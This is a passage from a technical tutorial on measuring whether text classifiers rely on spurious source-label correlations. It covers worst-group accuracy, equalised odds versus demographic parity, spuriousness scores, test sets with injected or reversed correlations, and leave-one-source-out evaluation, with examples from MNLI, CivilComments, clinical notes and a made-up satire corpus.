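*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) did much to establish the practice of reporting accuracy in the worst cell, which it called worst-group accuracy. One of its tasks was MNLI, where three labels and the presence or absence of negation words give six groups. A BERT model trained in the standard way classified 82.5% of the test examples correctly, but only 65.7% of those in its worst group. On the training data it scored at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so cell accuracies are informative only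 on documents the model hasn't seen.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained models with group DRO, which minimises the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. This barely helped until they stopped training early. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy rose to 77.7% and average accuracy was 81.4%.

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the cell accuracies, so M's accuracy can't fall below its worst-cell accuracy of 40% on any new mixture of the same kinds of documents.

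Worst-group accuracy is still a standard measure for text. It is the main measure in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), which tests language models on MNLI and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. *UNMASK* divides CivilComments into 16 cells, one for each combination of the two labels and eight demographic identities. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% on average and 59.0% in the worst cell. Retraining only its head on balanced groups raised worst-cell accuracy to 71.8% and lowered the average to 91.0%.

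However, the lowest score alone can hide a trade-off. *UNMASK* also debiased BERT with a product of experts, using two lists of suspect patterns. Accuracy in the worst cell was 66.0% with one list and 69.3% with the other. The model with the lower score was more accurate in all eight cells of harmless comments and less accurate in all eight cells of toxic ones. It raised fewer false alarms about comments that mentioned an identity, but it missed more abuse. Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it's worth publishing the whole table.

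### Equalised odds and demographic parity

Research on fairness offers several ways to compare groups, and two of the best known disagree about C. Equalised odds requires every source to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid S=A, Y=y) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid S=B, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

Demographic parity ignores the true label and requires the classifier to flag the same share of each source's documents:

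$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid S=A) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid S=B)$$

C satisfies equalised odds exactly but fails demographic parity, because it flags 82% of A's articles and 18% of B's. But A publishes more satire than B, and a perfect classifier would have an even larger gap, flagging 90% of A's articles and 10% of B's.

To satisfy demographic parity here, a classifier would have to flag the same number of articles, $n$, as satire from each source. A has 450 satirical articles and B has 50, so the classifier would make at least $|450-n|$ errors on A and $|n-50|$ on B. These add up to at least 400, which limits its accuracy to 60%. A classifier that labels everything as news would satisfy demographic parity, because it flags no articles from either source.

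Equalised odds is therefore the right measure for this corpus. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) give another reason to prefer it. They prove that if a classifier's scores have the same distribution in every group within each label, its average loss stays the same when the correlation between group and label changes. The average loss is a weighted average of the losses in each group-label cell, and changing the correlation shifts weight only between cells with the same label, which have equal losses. The proof assumes that the overall share of each label stays fixed and that each cell keeps the same kind of documents. They also show that demographic parity conflicts with this stability.

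Their result applies when the label and the group both shape the input, as a disease and a patient's sex both affect an X-ray. Satire fits this description, since a writer decides to write satire before choosing the words. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers that don't rely on a confounder at all, meaning that changing only the confounder never changes a prediction. It shows that any such classifier must satisfy equalised odds if the label shapes the text, but that the right measure can change when the text comes before the label.

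In one of their examples, the text shapes the label. The task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and the confounder is the review's sentiment. Suppose people write more cheerfully about books than about clothes, and book buyers give more helpful votes. Sentiment and votes are then correlated through a common cause, and a classifier that doesn't rely on sentiment must satisfy demographic parity instead. If the correlation came only from how someone selected the reviews, and sentiment didn't otherwise affect helpfulness, equalised odds would be the right measure again. It therefore helps to ask where the labels came from before choosing a measure. A gap like C's would be a warning sign in the first version of the review example, but not for satire.

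A classifier can pass the right test and still rely on the source. Veitch and colleagues point out that the conditions it tests describe whole distributions, while reliance concerns individual documents.

The two measures conflict less if every cell of the test set is the same size. With 50 articles in each cell, C flags half of each source's articles, while M flags 79% of A's and 21% of B's. Akbari and colleagues reported both demographic parity and the gap in true positive rates for their tweets, and their erasure method improved both. On skewed data, though, a smaller demographic parity gap could just mean that the classifier had become worse at recognising sentiment.

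Equalised odds can't be checked for a source that has only one label, because the check needs both a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Each publisher in the satire corpus of McHardy and colleagues has only one of these rates.

### The spuriousness score

The spuriousness score that Kumar and colleagues used to judge adversarial removal depends on a clean classifier, one trained so that it had no reason to use the confounder. Its formula is

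$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_f(\text{conflicting})}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{conflicting})} \right|$$

With C as the clean classifier, M scores $|1 - 40/90|$, or about 0.56. S scores 1 and C scores 0.

Kumar and colleagues usually trained the clean classifier on documents that all had the same value of the confounder, so it couldn't learn to associate different values with different labels. For MNLI they used only examples without negation words, and for the tweets they used only those by women or only those in Standard American English. For the experiment that began with a clean classifier, they used uncorrelated data instead, which has the advantage of showing the classifier both values.

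Both approaches leave less training data. A clean classifier for the invented corpus could train on A's articles alone, but 90% of them are satire, so it would learn to favour that label. Balancing the labels would leave about 500 articles of each kind from the full corpus of 10,000. A classifier trained on so few articles might be weak, and it would never have seen B's style of satire. If it reached only 60% in the conflicting cells, M's score would drop from 0.56 to 0.33 without any change in M. It's fairer to give the clean classifier and the one under test training sets of the same size.

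A high score can also come from general weakness rather than reliance on the source. A classifier that guesses at random gets 50% in every cell, so its score is $|1 - 50/90|$, or 0.44, even though it ignores the source. The gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy is zero for random guessing and 58 points for M, so it helps to report this gap alongside the score. The absolute value also hides whether conflicting accuracy is above or below 90%. Accuracies of 81% and 99% both give a score of 0.1, but in the second case debiasing might have pushed the classifier too far, so that it now treats A's style as a sign of news.

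Kumar and colleagues checked the score against a direct intervention, using their artificial dataset of number words and sentence length. Each sentence began with ten words, and they lengthened those containing number words by adding the word "pad" ten times. They could then add or remove the padding and measure how much the classifier's predicted probability changed.

Across classifiers trained with an adversary, this change had a correlation of 0.83 with the spuriousness score when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 0.95 when 30% were. These correlations are encouraging, but judging by the reported p-values, each rests on only about six data points, so the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.98. Padding is also a much simpler confounder than a publisher's house style.

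### How many documents a cell needs

The conflicting cells matter most and are usually the smallest. M's 40% comes from 100 conflicting articles, so its 95% interval is about ten points either way. For the 50 satirical articles from B alone, it is about 14 points either way. To estimate an accuracy $a$ to within $d$, a cell needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, a(1-a)}{d^2}$$

documents. For an accuracy of 40%, that means about 370 documents for a margin of five points and just over 1,000 for three. A random sample would need about 3,700 articles to include 370 conflicting ones. It is cheaper to collect extra documents for the conflicting cells, which doesn't distort their accuracies because each cell has its own denominator.

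The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. S gets none of the 100 conflicting articles right, so the formula would give a margin of zero. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses the Wilson interval instead, which here runs from 0% to 3.7%. The toolbox also lets users set a minimum size for the groups they compare.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a cautionary example from a public hospital dataset. The data included few deaths and few black patients, and the apparently large gap in performance between black and white patients was well within the 95% interval.

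A large difference is detectable even in a small cell. *UNMASK* uses a two-proportion test to check whether, among examples for which a label is wrong, a model predicts that label more often when a suspect pattern is present. The equivalent test for M compares the share of news articles it flags from A (30 of 50) with the share it flags from B (9 of 450). The difference is more than 14 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Other properties of the documents might, so *UNMASK* treats a positive result as a reason to intervene on the pattern, not as proof that the model uses it.

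Smaller improvements are harder to confirm. Suppose debiasing corrects 20 of M's mistakes on the 100 conflicting articles but introduces 10 new ones, so that accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. Because both classifiers labelled the same articles, the comparison should use only the 30 on which they differ. If the two classifiers were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 20–10 would occur about 10% of the time.

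Picking out the worst cell adds bias, because the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in every cell and each cell has 50 test documents, the worst of four cells will average about 85.5%, and the worst of sixteen about 82%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes this point about image datasets with many groups and suggests averaging the three worst groups. Using that average to select models usually led to fairer ones. Another remedy is to find the worst cell on the validation set and report that cell's accuracy on the test set.

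### When a gap has another cause

A classifier can do worse on one source because that source's documents are harder to classify. Suppose B's writers are more subtle than A's, and a classifier that uses only content gets 90% of A's articles right but 75% of B's, whatever the label. Its true positive rate is then 90% for A and 75% for B, and its false positive rate is 10% for A and 25% for B. This fails equalised odds, but the harder source has a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate. M instead has higher rates of both kinds for A, because coming from A raises an article's satire score.

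If only B's satire is subtle and its news is as easy as A's, the true positive rate falls and the false positive rate stays the same, and it's hard to tell difficulty from reliance by the rates alone. A clean classifier helps here because it should struggle in the same cell. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, turned a similar idea into a statistic:

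$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. If it predicts the worst group's labels much better than the ordinary model does, the shortcut probably caused the ordinary model's errors. $K$ was 1.00 for CivilComments but −0.15 for MNLI, where reweighting didn't help.

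The 12-point improvement that Sagawa and colleagues got from group DRO with early stopping doesn't show that negation words caused the original errors, even though it seems to conflict with the MNLI result. Group DRO gives extra weight to any group with a high loss, whatever the reason.

Bell and colleagues then compared the worst-group accuracies of 22 training methods across several benchmarks. They expected the same methods to do well on benchmarks with similar values of $K$. MNLI failed this test with a score of −0.04, while CivilComments scored 0.30 and the best benchmarks scored 0.41. The method with the best worst-group accuracy on one image benchmark was second worst on another. A debiasing method's published worst-group accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the error in each cell of one's own data.

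Mislabelled documents also create accuracy gaps, because they make up a larger share of the conflicting cells. Suppose 2% of the labels in the invented test set are wrong. Nine of A's 450 satirical articles are labelled news, and one of its 50 news articles is labelled satire. The cell for news from A then holds 58 articles, nine of which are really satire. A perfect classifier would score 84.5% there and 99.8% in the cell for satire from A, a gap of 15 points caused entirely by the wrong labels.

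Wrong labels are a realistic worry. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks already contain them, and it tests methods on data with up to 60% of the labels corrupted in the minority groups alone. Since the conflicting cells are small, someone can usually check their labels by hand.

Documents in a conflicting cell may also be unrepresentative. If all of a satirical site's non-satirical pages are subscription notices, a classifier could score 100% on them and still misclassify a serious article from the same site. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group in a dataset of celebrity photographs. One method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7%, although that method had scored slightly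 higher than the paper's own on the original data.

### What AUROC and a single threshold can hide

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but pooling the sources gives it the same problem as overall accuracy, because most pairs of a satirical and an ordinary article come from the aligned cells. We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming that the scores in each cell follow a bell curve of the same width, placed so that a single threshold gives the accuracies in the first table. S simply gives A's articles a higher score than B's.

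| Articles compared | S | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All satire with all news | 0.90 | 0.965 | 0.974 |
| A's satire with A's news | 0.50 | 0.965 | 0.90 |
| B's satire with B's news | 0.50 | 0.965 | 0.90 |
| B's satire with A's news | 0.00 | 0.965 | 0.36 |

M has a higher pooled AUROC than C. Calculating AUROC separately for each source correctly puts C ahead, but M's two figures are equal and respectable, so they don't show that it treats the sources differently. Every article within a source gets the same boost or penalty for its publisher, which leaves the ranking within that source unchanged. The last row shows the problem because it compares articles across sources. M ranks a satirical article from B above a news article from A only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

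The choice of threshold can also hide a gap in error rates. Raising M's threshold until it flags only 17% of A's satire would cut the false positive rate for A from 60% to about 0.3%. The false positive rates for A and B would then be almost equal, but M would flag almost none of B's satire. Makar and D'Amour avoid this problem by comparing scores, rather than thresholded predictions, within each label.

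Each source could also have its own threshold. With a higher threshold for A and a lower one for B, M would be right on 81.6% of the articles in every cell and satisfy equalised odds. The thresholds would compensate for the scores' dependence on the publisher but wouldn't remove it. That may be acceptable if every future document comes from A or B, but a new publisher would have no threshold.

### Equal error rates for the wrong reason

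A classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still make many errors. Random guessing satisfies it, and has higher worst-cell accuracy than M (50% versus 40%). If an adversary damaged M until it was right 60% of the time in every cell, the gap would vanish and worst-cell accuracy would rise by 20 points. But accuracy in the aligned cells would fall by 38 points, and the classifier would be far worse than C at recognising satire from either publisher.

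Debiasing can also lower both overall and worst-group accuracy. When *UNMASK* retrained only BERT's head on balanced groups from MNLI, overall accuracy fell by 3.4 points and worst-group accuracy collapsed. The same method had raised accuracy in the worst cell by almost 13 points on CivilComments, so its effect on one task did not predict its effect on the other. Comparing all four cells with a clean classifier's makes this kind of failure easy to spot, because successful debiasing should raise the conflicting cells to the clean classifier's level without lowering the aligned cells below it.

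## Weakening or reversing the source-label correlation at test time

A classifier that relies on the source does well as long as each source keeps the mix of labels it had in training. You can test for this reliance by running the same trained classifier on several test sets drawn from one pool of documents. In the first set, source and label are correlated as in training, in the second they are uncorrelated, and in the third the correlation is reversed. You can then plot the score against the strength of the correlation.

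### From aligned to reversed

Let $q$ be the share of test documents in the aligned cells. A classifier with accuracy $a$ in those cells and $c$ in the conflicting ones has overall accuracy

$$\text{accuracy}(q) = qa + (1-q)c = c + (a-c)\,q$$

This is a straight line, and its slope is the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy. The three classifiers from the invented corpus have very different slopes:

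| Share in aligned cells | S (source only) | C (content only) | M (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in training | 90% | 90% | 92.2% |
| 0.5, no correlation | 50% | 90% | 69% |
| 0.1, reversed | 10% | 90% | 45.8% |

M is more accurate than C only when the aligned share is above 0.86. A random split of the corpus has an aligned share of 0.9, just high enough for M to look better.

The cell accuracies determine the line for accuracy, so you can draw it without resampling. Resampling is useful for scores that aren't averages over single documents, such as F1 or AUROC. With the same bell curves as before, M's AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.79 to 0.46 across the three test sets, while C's stays at 0.965.

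The overall share of each label and of each source should stay the same in every test set. Otherwise the score could change because satire had become more common, or because more articles came from a difficult publisher. With both held fixed, adding one satirical article from A means removing a news article from A and a satirical article from B, and adding a news article from B. The number of correct answers then changes on average by

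$$a_{A,\text{satire}} - a_{A,\text{news}} - a_{B,\text{satire}} + a_{B,\text{news}}$$

If B's articles are harder to classify whatever their label, accuracy stays the same as the correlation changes. A classifier that gets 90% of A's articles right and 75% of B's, for example, stays at 82.5%. But if only B's satire is harder, accuracy falls by six points between the aligned and reversed test sets even if the classifier ignores the publisher.

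The line also depends on the texts within each cell staying the same. Resampling ensures this, but real changes often don't. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that first selects notes likely to mention drug abuse and later sends all its notes. A smaller share of the notes will then be positive, and the positive ones may also be less explicit. The curve can't predict the effect of that second change.

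The smallest cell limits the size of a reversed test set. The invented test set has only 50 articles in each conflicting cell, so a reversed version without repeats could hold about 111 articles, with a margin of error of about nine points. Repeating articles makes the test set larger but adds no information.

### Why flatness matters more than height

M has the highest value in the table, 92.2%, because it uses both the publisher and the content. If the documents in each cell are otherwise comparable, changing the correlation changes only the publisher's contribution, so the slope distinguishes C from M.

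Tan and colleagues prove one direction of this, that if a classifier doesn't rely on the source, its average loss stays the same as the correlation changes. Their proof resembles Makar and D'Amour's argument for equalised odds and also requires the share of each label to stay fixed. It needs further conditions when the text influences the label, as with helpfulness votes. They also assume that the content the classifier should use isn't linked to the source, which would be false if one publisher's satire were subtler.

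The converse doesn't hold. Random guessing produces a flat line at 50%, and so does a classifier that is always right about A and always wrong about B. A flat curve is therefore a good sign only if it is also reasonably high, ideally close to the curve of a clean classifier.

### Injected shifts in tweets and film reviews

Landeiro and Culotta built test sets like these to evaluate their adjustment method. In one task, a classifier predicted from tweets whether a user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They used 6,000 users, with equal numbers for each combination of city and gender. In another task, the classifier labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and the confounder was whether the film was horror.

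They injected the correlation by choosing which documents to keep, without altering any labels. For example, they could select training users so that 30% of the men lived in New York and test users so that 90% did, while keeping each city and each gender at 50% of users. They varied this percentage from 10 to 90 in the training and test data separately, and repeated each combination with five random splits.

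On the tweets, ordinary logistic regression was much less accurate when the training and test correlations were far apart. Under those large shifts, the strongly adjusted version was about 20 points more accurate. When the correlations matched, it was at most about two points behind the best alternative. Training on a balanced subsample did about as well as the adjusted version under large shifts on tweets, but about ten points worse than the other methods on film reviews, where horror films were rare and balancing discarded most of the data.

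In their graphs, accuracy is highest in the middle and falls on both sides, whereas M's line slopes only one way. This is because they retrained the classifiers for each training correlation and plotted accuracy against the difference between the training and test correlations. The classifiers at one end of the graph were trained with most of the men in New York, and those at the other end with most of the men in Los Angeles. To judge a single debiased classifier, it's better to plot its own line.

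The classifiers' weights support the explanation that the adjusted version relied less on gender. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, ordinary regression gave some weight to words such as "makeup" and "nails". Adjustment moved those weights close to zero but kept fairly large weights on words such as "brooklyn" and "dodgers".

Landeiro and Culotta also used injected shifts to choose the strength of the adjustment, $v$. They split the training data into many pairs of tuning and validation sets with different correlations, and picked the strength that maximised

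$$\mu(F1_v) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\sigma(F1_v)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of F1 across the pairs, and a smaller $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on a stable score. The same procedure would work for choosing the strength of an adversary. It avoids the problem with an ordinary development set, which would favour M over C.

Not every confounder produces a slope. When the task was to predict sentiment in Yelp reviews, adjusting for the reviewer's gender made predictions slightly worse. A separate classifier could predict gender from the reviews with an F1 of only 0.64, so the text contained little gender information for the sentiment classifier to exploit.

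### Shifts that happened by themselves

Injected shifts can be much larger than any that occur in use, so Landeiro and Culotta also looked for natural ones. They trained classifiers to predict the party of members of the US Congress from tweets written in late 2013, then tested them on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. The difference between training and test correlations ranged from about −0.1 to 0.4, compared with up to 1.6 for the injected shifts. Even so, ordinary regression's F1 fell from 0.785 with no shift to 0.64 at the largest shift. The adjusted classifier's F1 was about eight points higher at that shift.

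Some of that fall may be due to changes in politicians' vocabulary over two years, which alter the texts within each cell. The adjusted classifier's advantage is better evidence that the changing correlation caused part of the fall.

In the Canadian Parliament experiment, the task was to tell Liberals from Conservatives by their speeches, and the confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so the correlation between being Liberal and being in government reversed completely, from 1 to −1. With training data almost entirely from the earlier parliament, adjustment did worse than balanced subsampling, because party and government status were nearly the same variable. Adjustment needed 58 examples from the later parliament to overtake subsampling. A corpus in which each source has only one label has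 the same problem, and adding a few documents with the missing source-label combinations could make a large difference there too.

### Clinical notes from two hospitals

The clinical notes that Ding and colleagues pooled came from the University of Washington and from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records. They trained classifiers on 2,000 notes, setting the rates of drug abuse to 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, close to the original ones, and tested them on 500. To describe the correlation they used the ratio

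$$\alpha = \frac{P(\text{drug abuse} \mid \text{MIMIC})}{P(\text{drug abuse} \mid \text{Washington})}$$

which was 0.4 in training. They varied it between 0 and 10 at test time, along with the proportion of notes from each hospital, and ended up with 1,287 feasible settings, each repeated five times.

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a classifier ranks positive notes above negative ones. With individual words as input, the plain classifier scored between 0.87 and 0.95 in the settings they describe, while the adjusted one varied less, between 0.90 and 0.94. As more of the positive cases came from MIMIC, the adjusted classifier led by 0.02 to 0.04, a somewhat smaller lead than with sentence embeddings. With either input, it fell slightly behind when even more of the positive cases came from Washington.

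When the source-label correlation is stronger at test time than in training, you'd expect a classifier that has stopped using the source to do slightly worse than the plain classifier, because the source predicts the label even better than it did in training. A test that only strengthened the original correlation would make this look like a failure of debiasing. Tan and colleagues recommend testing shifts in both directions.

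In a follow-up, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) summarised each curve by fitting a straight line to AUPRC against $\log \alpha$. A slope of zero means the score doesn't depend on the correlation. When 20% of all notes were positive, adjustment reduced the size of the slope from 0.035 to 0.005 for a classifier using sentence embeddings.

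They also tried embeddings from Llama 2, a much larger language model. Without adjustment, the curves for these embeddings were flatter than those for the sentence embeddings, but only slightly flatter than those for individual words. On a hate-speech task, both kinds of embedding gave clearly higher curves than individual words, but the slopes were only slightly smaller. A more capable language model can therefore raise the whole curve but leave much of the slope.

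A slope is less reliable when few documents support it. Sheng and colleagues tested their dementia classifier under full reversal, so if dementia was five times as common among men in training, it was five times as common among women in the test set. Under this reversal, setting some of the gender-related weights to zero cut the gap in false positive rates between men and women from 0.23 to 0.03, while AUPRC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. But a test set of 150 examples built this way has only 12 or 13 healthy women, so one more false positive would raise their rate by about 8 percentage points. The experiment also drew its 750 training, validation and test examples from 290 transcripts, so many were duplicates.

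### Eighteen training methods under reversal

Tan and colleagues turned this kind of test into a software toolkit and used it to compare 18 ways of training a classifier. In the training data, positive cases were four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the main test it was the other way round. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy for the worst-performing group. (This score changes with the correlation, so it can't be accuracy in a single cell.)

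| Training method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Balancing by repeating documents | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Balancing by discarding documents | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Adversary | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Adversary that also receives the label | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Neither adversary improved the average. Giving the adversary the label should in theory help it remove source information within each label, but this version did worse than ordinary training on hate speech. Balancing the training data worked best, even when it meant discarding documents. These results cover one training correlation and three datasets, and standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.06 make the smaller differences hard to interpret. The comparison also omits Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment method, although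 the toolkit includes it.

Across five random seeds, a classifier's score at the training correlation poorly predicted its score after the correlation was reversed, so it is a poor basis for choosing a classifier. Tan and colleagues also followed ordinary training step by step and found no point at which the score after reversal came close to the score at the training correlation, so stopping earlier wouldn't have solved the problem.

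On all three datasets, the score was almost linear in $\log \alpha$, with $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97. Much of this linearity follows from the arithmetic of mixing cells. One proposed use of the line is to estimate a deployed classifier's performance by monitoring $\alpha$ in new data. Monitoring $\alpha$ would require true labels for at least a sample of the new documents, and the estimate would be wrong if the documents themselves had changed.

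### Training on two cells and testing on the other two

An extreme version of the test trains a classifier only on the aligned cells, where source and content always agree, and tests it only on the conflicting cells, where they always disagree. The classifier has learned the source if it labels B's satire as news and A's news as satire, and the content if it labels both correctly.

This off-diagonal test measures which feature a training method learns when source and content predict the training labels equally well. It suits corpora in which every source has a single label, because the conflicting documents are needed only for testing, and a few hundred labelled by hand may be enough. It doesn't replace the curve for a classifier trained on a weaker correlation, where learning the content could reduce training error.

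In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small language model to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. When they gave it Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language. They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, such as formality, topic and whether a passage contains false claims, and trained on each of the two ways to combine a pair's values. A single strength score for each feature predicted which one the model would classify by in 92.4% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Language was among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

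Strength also depended on the training method. The scores for fine-tuned models correlated only weakly with those for linear probes on the same model's activations, so the feature a probe uses is a poor predictor of the one a fine-tuned classifier will use. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned models rely on it more but hardly affected the probes. Language models wrote and checked the passages, so the ranking of features may not hold for natural text.

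### When the classifier switches to another shortcut

A flat curve is evidence only about the confounder you varied. Suppose 90% of the satire at both publishers is short and 90% of the news is long. A classifier that sorted articles by length alone would be right 90% of the time in every cell, and its curve would be identical to C's.

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested whether debiasing can cause this kind of switch. They built six tasks, three with sequences of numbers and three with pairs of sentences, and planted two shortcuts in each. The first was a specific word or number that tended to appear with a particular label, and the second was a match between the two sequences or sentences. They debiased BERT against only the first shortcut, as if the second were unknown.

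They measured reliance by counting how often the prediction matched the label associated with a shortcut. A model that ignores the shortcut should match that label half the time. If the match rate is $g$ on test data where the shortcut and the label are uncorrelated, the slope of the accuracy line for that shortcut is $2g - 1$. M would have a match rate of 0.79 for the publisher, which gives its slope of 0.58.

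The table shows match rates before and after debiasing by reweighting, which gives less weight to training examples that the targeted shortcut predicts correctly. The last column is accuracy on examples with neither shortcut.

| Task | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99, 0.50 | 0.53, 0.59 | 94.5%, 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.61, 0.90 | 83.0%, 80.1% |
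| Divisibility of sums | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.69, 1.00 | 49.9%, 49.9% |
| Synonyms or antonyms | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.75, 1.00 | 67.6%, 67.1% |
| Logical inference | 0.85, 0.49 | 0.64, 0.90 | 100.0%, 99.7% |
| Commonsense inference | 0.92, 0.47 | 0.73, 1.00 | 50.2%, 51.1% |

A curve for the targeted shortcut would be almost flat after debiasing on every task. On the divisibility task, though, debiasing had replaced the targeted shortcut with the hidden one without teaching the model the task. The slope for the hidden shortcut would rise from 0.37 to 0.99, and the model would still be guessing whenever both shortcuts were absent.

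Reweighting and product of experts both increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation, which trains the model to be less certain about examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label, increased it in three tasks and reduced it in the other three. The tasks are artificial and have two strong shortcuts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real corpora. But it is common for another easy clue to predict the label and for the debiasing method not to penalise its use, which are the conditions that produced the effect.

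The logical inference task also shows why the test set must include conflicting documents. After reweighting, the model was 99.7% accurate when neither shortcut was present, so it had learned the logic. When the hidden shortcut was present, its predictions still matched that shortcut 90% of the time. Removing publishers' names and other obvious clues from a test set could hide a classifier's reliance on them in the same way, because the classifier would then use content that it otherwise ignores.

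If you can label other attributes, such as length, topic, genre or date, you can plot a separate curve for each. The attributes should vary independently within each label where possible. If one publisher's satire is shorter than the other's, for example, the curve for publisher will also reflect reliance on length.

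## Testing on sources left out of training

Changing the correlation between source and label tests a classifier on new mixtures of its training sources. Many classifiers also have to label documents from sources that supplied no training data, such as a new satirical site. The source-only baseline has no rule for such a site, and a classifier that mostly recognises its training publishers may do little better. Leave-one-source-out evaluation directly measures performance on unseen sources. You train on all the sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source.

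### One fold per source

Each round of training and testing is called a fold. A careful version goes like this:

1. Remove duplicates across sources, including copies that differ only in formatting.
2. Set aside all the documents from one source as the test set.
3. Set aside one or more of the remaining sources for validation. Use them to choose the adversary's strength, the stopping point and the decision threshold.
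4. Train the debiased model on the other sources with several random seeds. Train the undebiased model on the same fold, and choose its settings in the same way.
5. Test both models on the source you set aside in step 2.
6. Repeat for every source, and list the results source by source before computing any average.

A document that appears in two sources is not new to the classifier when you leave only one of them out of training. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled 13 public collections of Skills, which are installable packages of instructions for AI agents. Their 8,414 malicious records contained 7,539 distinct texts. They excluded 34 of these because they were labelled malicious in one collection and harmless in another. Before holding out three of the collections, they removed eight texts that appeared both in that group and in other collections. In the malicious-prompt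 data, Fomin found that 10.5% of texts had an exact duplicate in another dataset. All of these texts were harmless, so the duplicates probably made the harmless datasets look easier to classify than they were.

Almost any classifier does worse on a new source, so the undebiased model has to be trained and tested on the same folds as the debiased one. The effect of debiasing is the difference between the two models' performance on the source left out.

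This procedure evaluates a training method rather than a single finished classifier. Each fold trains a new model, and the model you deploy is trained on every source, so it is never tested on an unseen one. The procedure also needs more than two sources. In the invented corpus, leaving out B leaves only A's articles, so the source can't help predict the label during training and an adversary has nothing to remove.

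### Choosing the adversary's strength without the test source

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing a model's settings. They used seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons, and left out one domain at a time. For each of nine training methods, they tried 20 random settings per test domain and repeated the whole study three times.

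The table shows accuracy on the left-out domain. The last two columns cover a single dataset of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for a representation on which the same linear classifier works best in every domain.

| Settings chosen on | Plain training, average | Adversary, average | Plain training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
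|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.4 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8 | 61.2 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test domain itself | 68.9 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Choosing settings on the test domain raised the average for plain training by about two points. On the coloured digits, IRM looked no better than plain training when its settings came from the training domains, but almost 12 points better when they came from the test domain. That advantage wouldn't be available on a new domain, because choosing settings this way requires labelled examples from it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark methods. They recommend that anyone who reports such results label them clearly and limit access to the test domain.

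No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules, and the adversary was always slightly worse than plain training.

The second row is some evidence against the procedure above, because leaving out training domains gave worse results than using spare images from them. Most of the difference comes from the coloured digits. Without them, the gap for plain training shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. That dataset has only three domains, so with one held out for testing, leaving out another means training on just one. The results are probably a poor guide to training on two.

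In the other six datasets, the domain changes how the images look but probably doesn't predict the label, so validation on familiar domains would not have favoured a classifier that relied on the domain. In a corpus where the source does predict the label, validation on familiar sources would favour classifier M over C. Separate validation sources are safer there, provided there are enough of them. With only three or four sources, it may be better to fix the settings in advance, or to choose them using injected shifts, as Landeiro and Culotta did.

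Validating in turn on each source not held out for testing also takes many more training runs than using one fixed group of validation sources in each fold. With 12 sources and 20 settings, it takes 2,640 runs instead of 240.

### Political leaning at unfamiliar outlets

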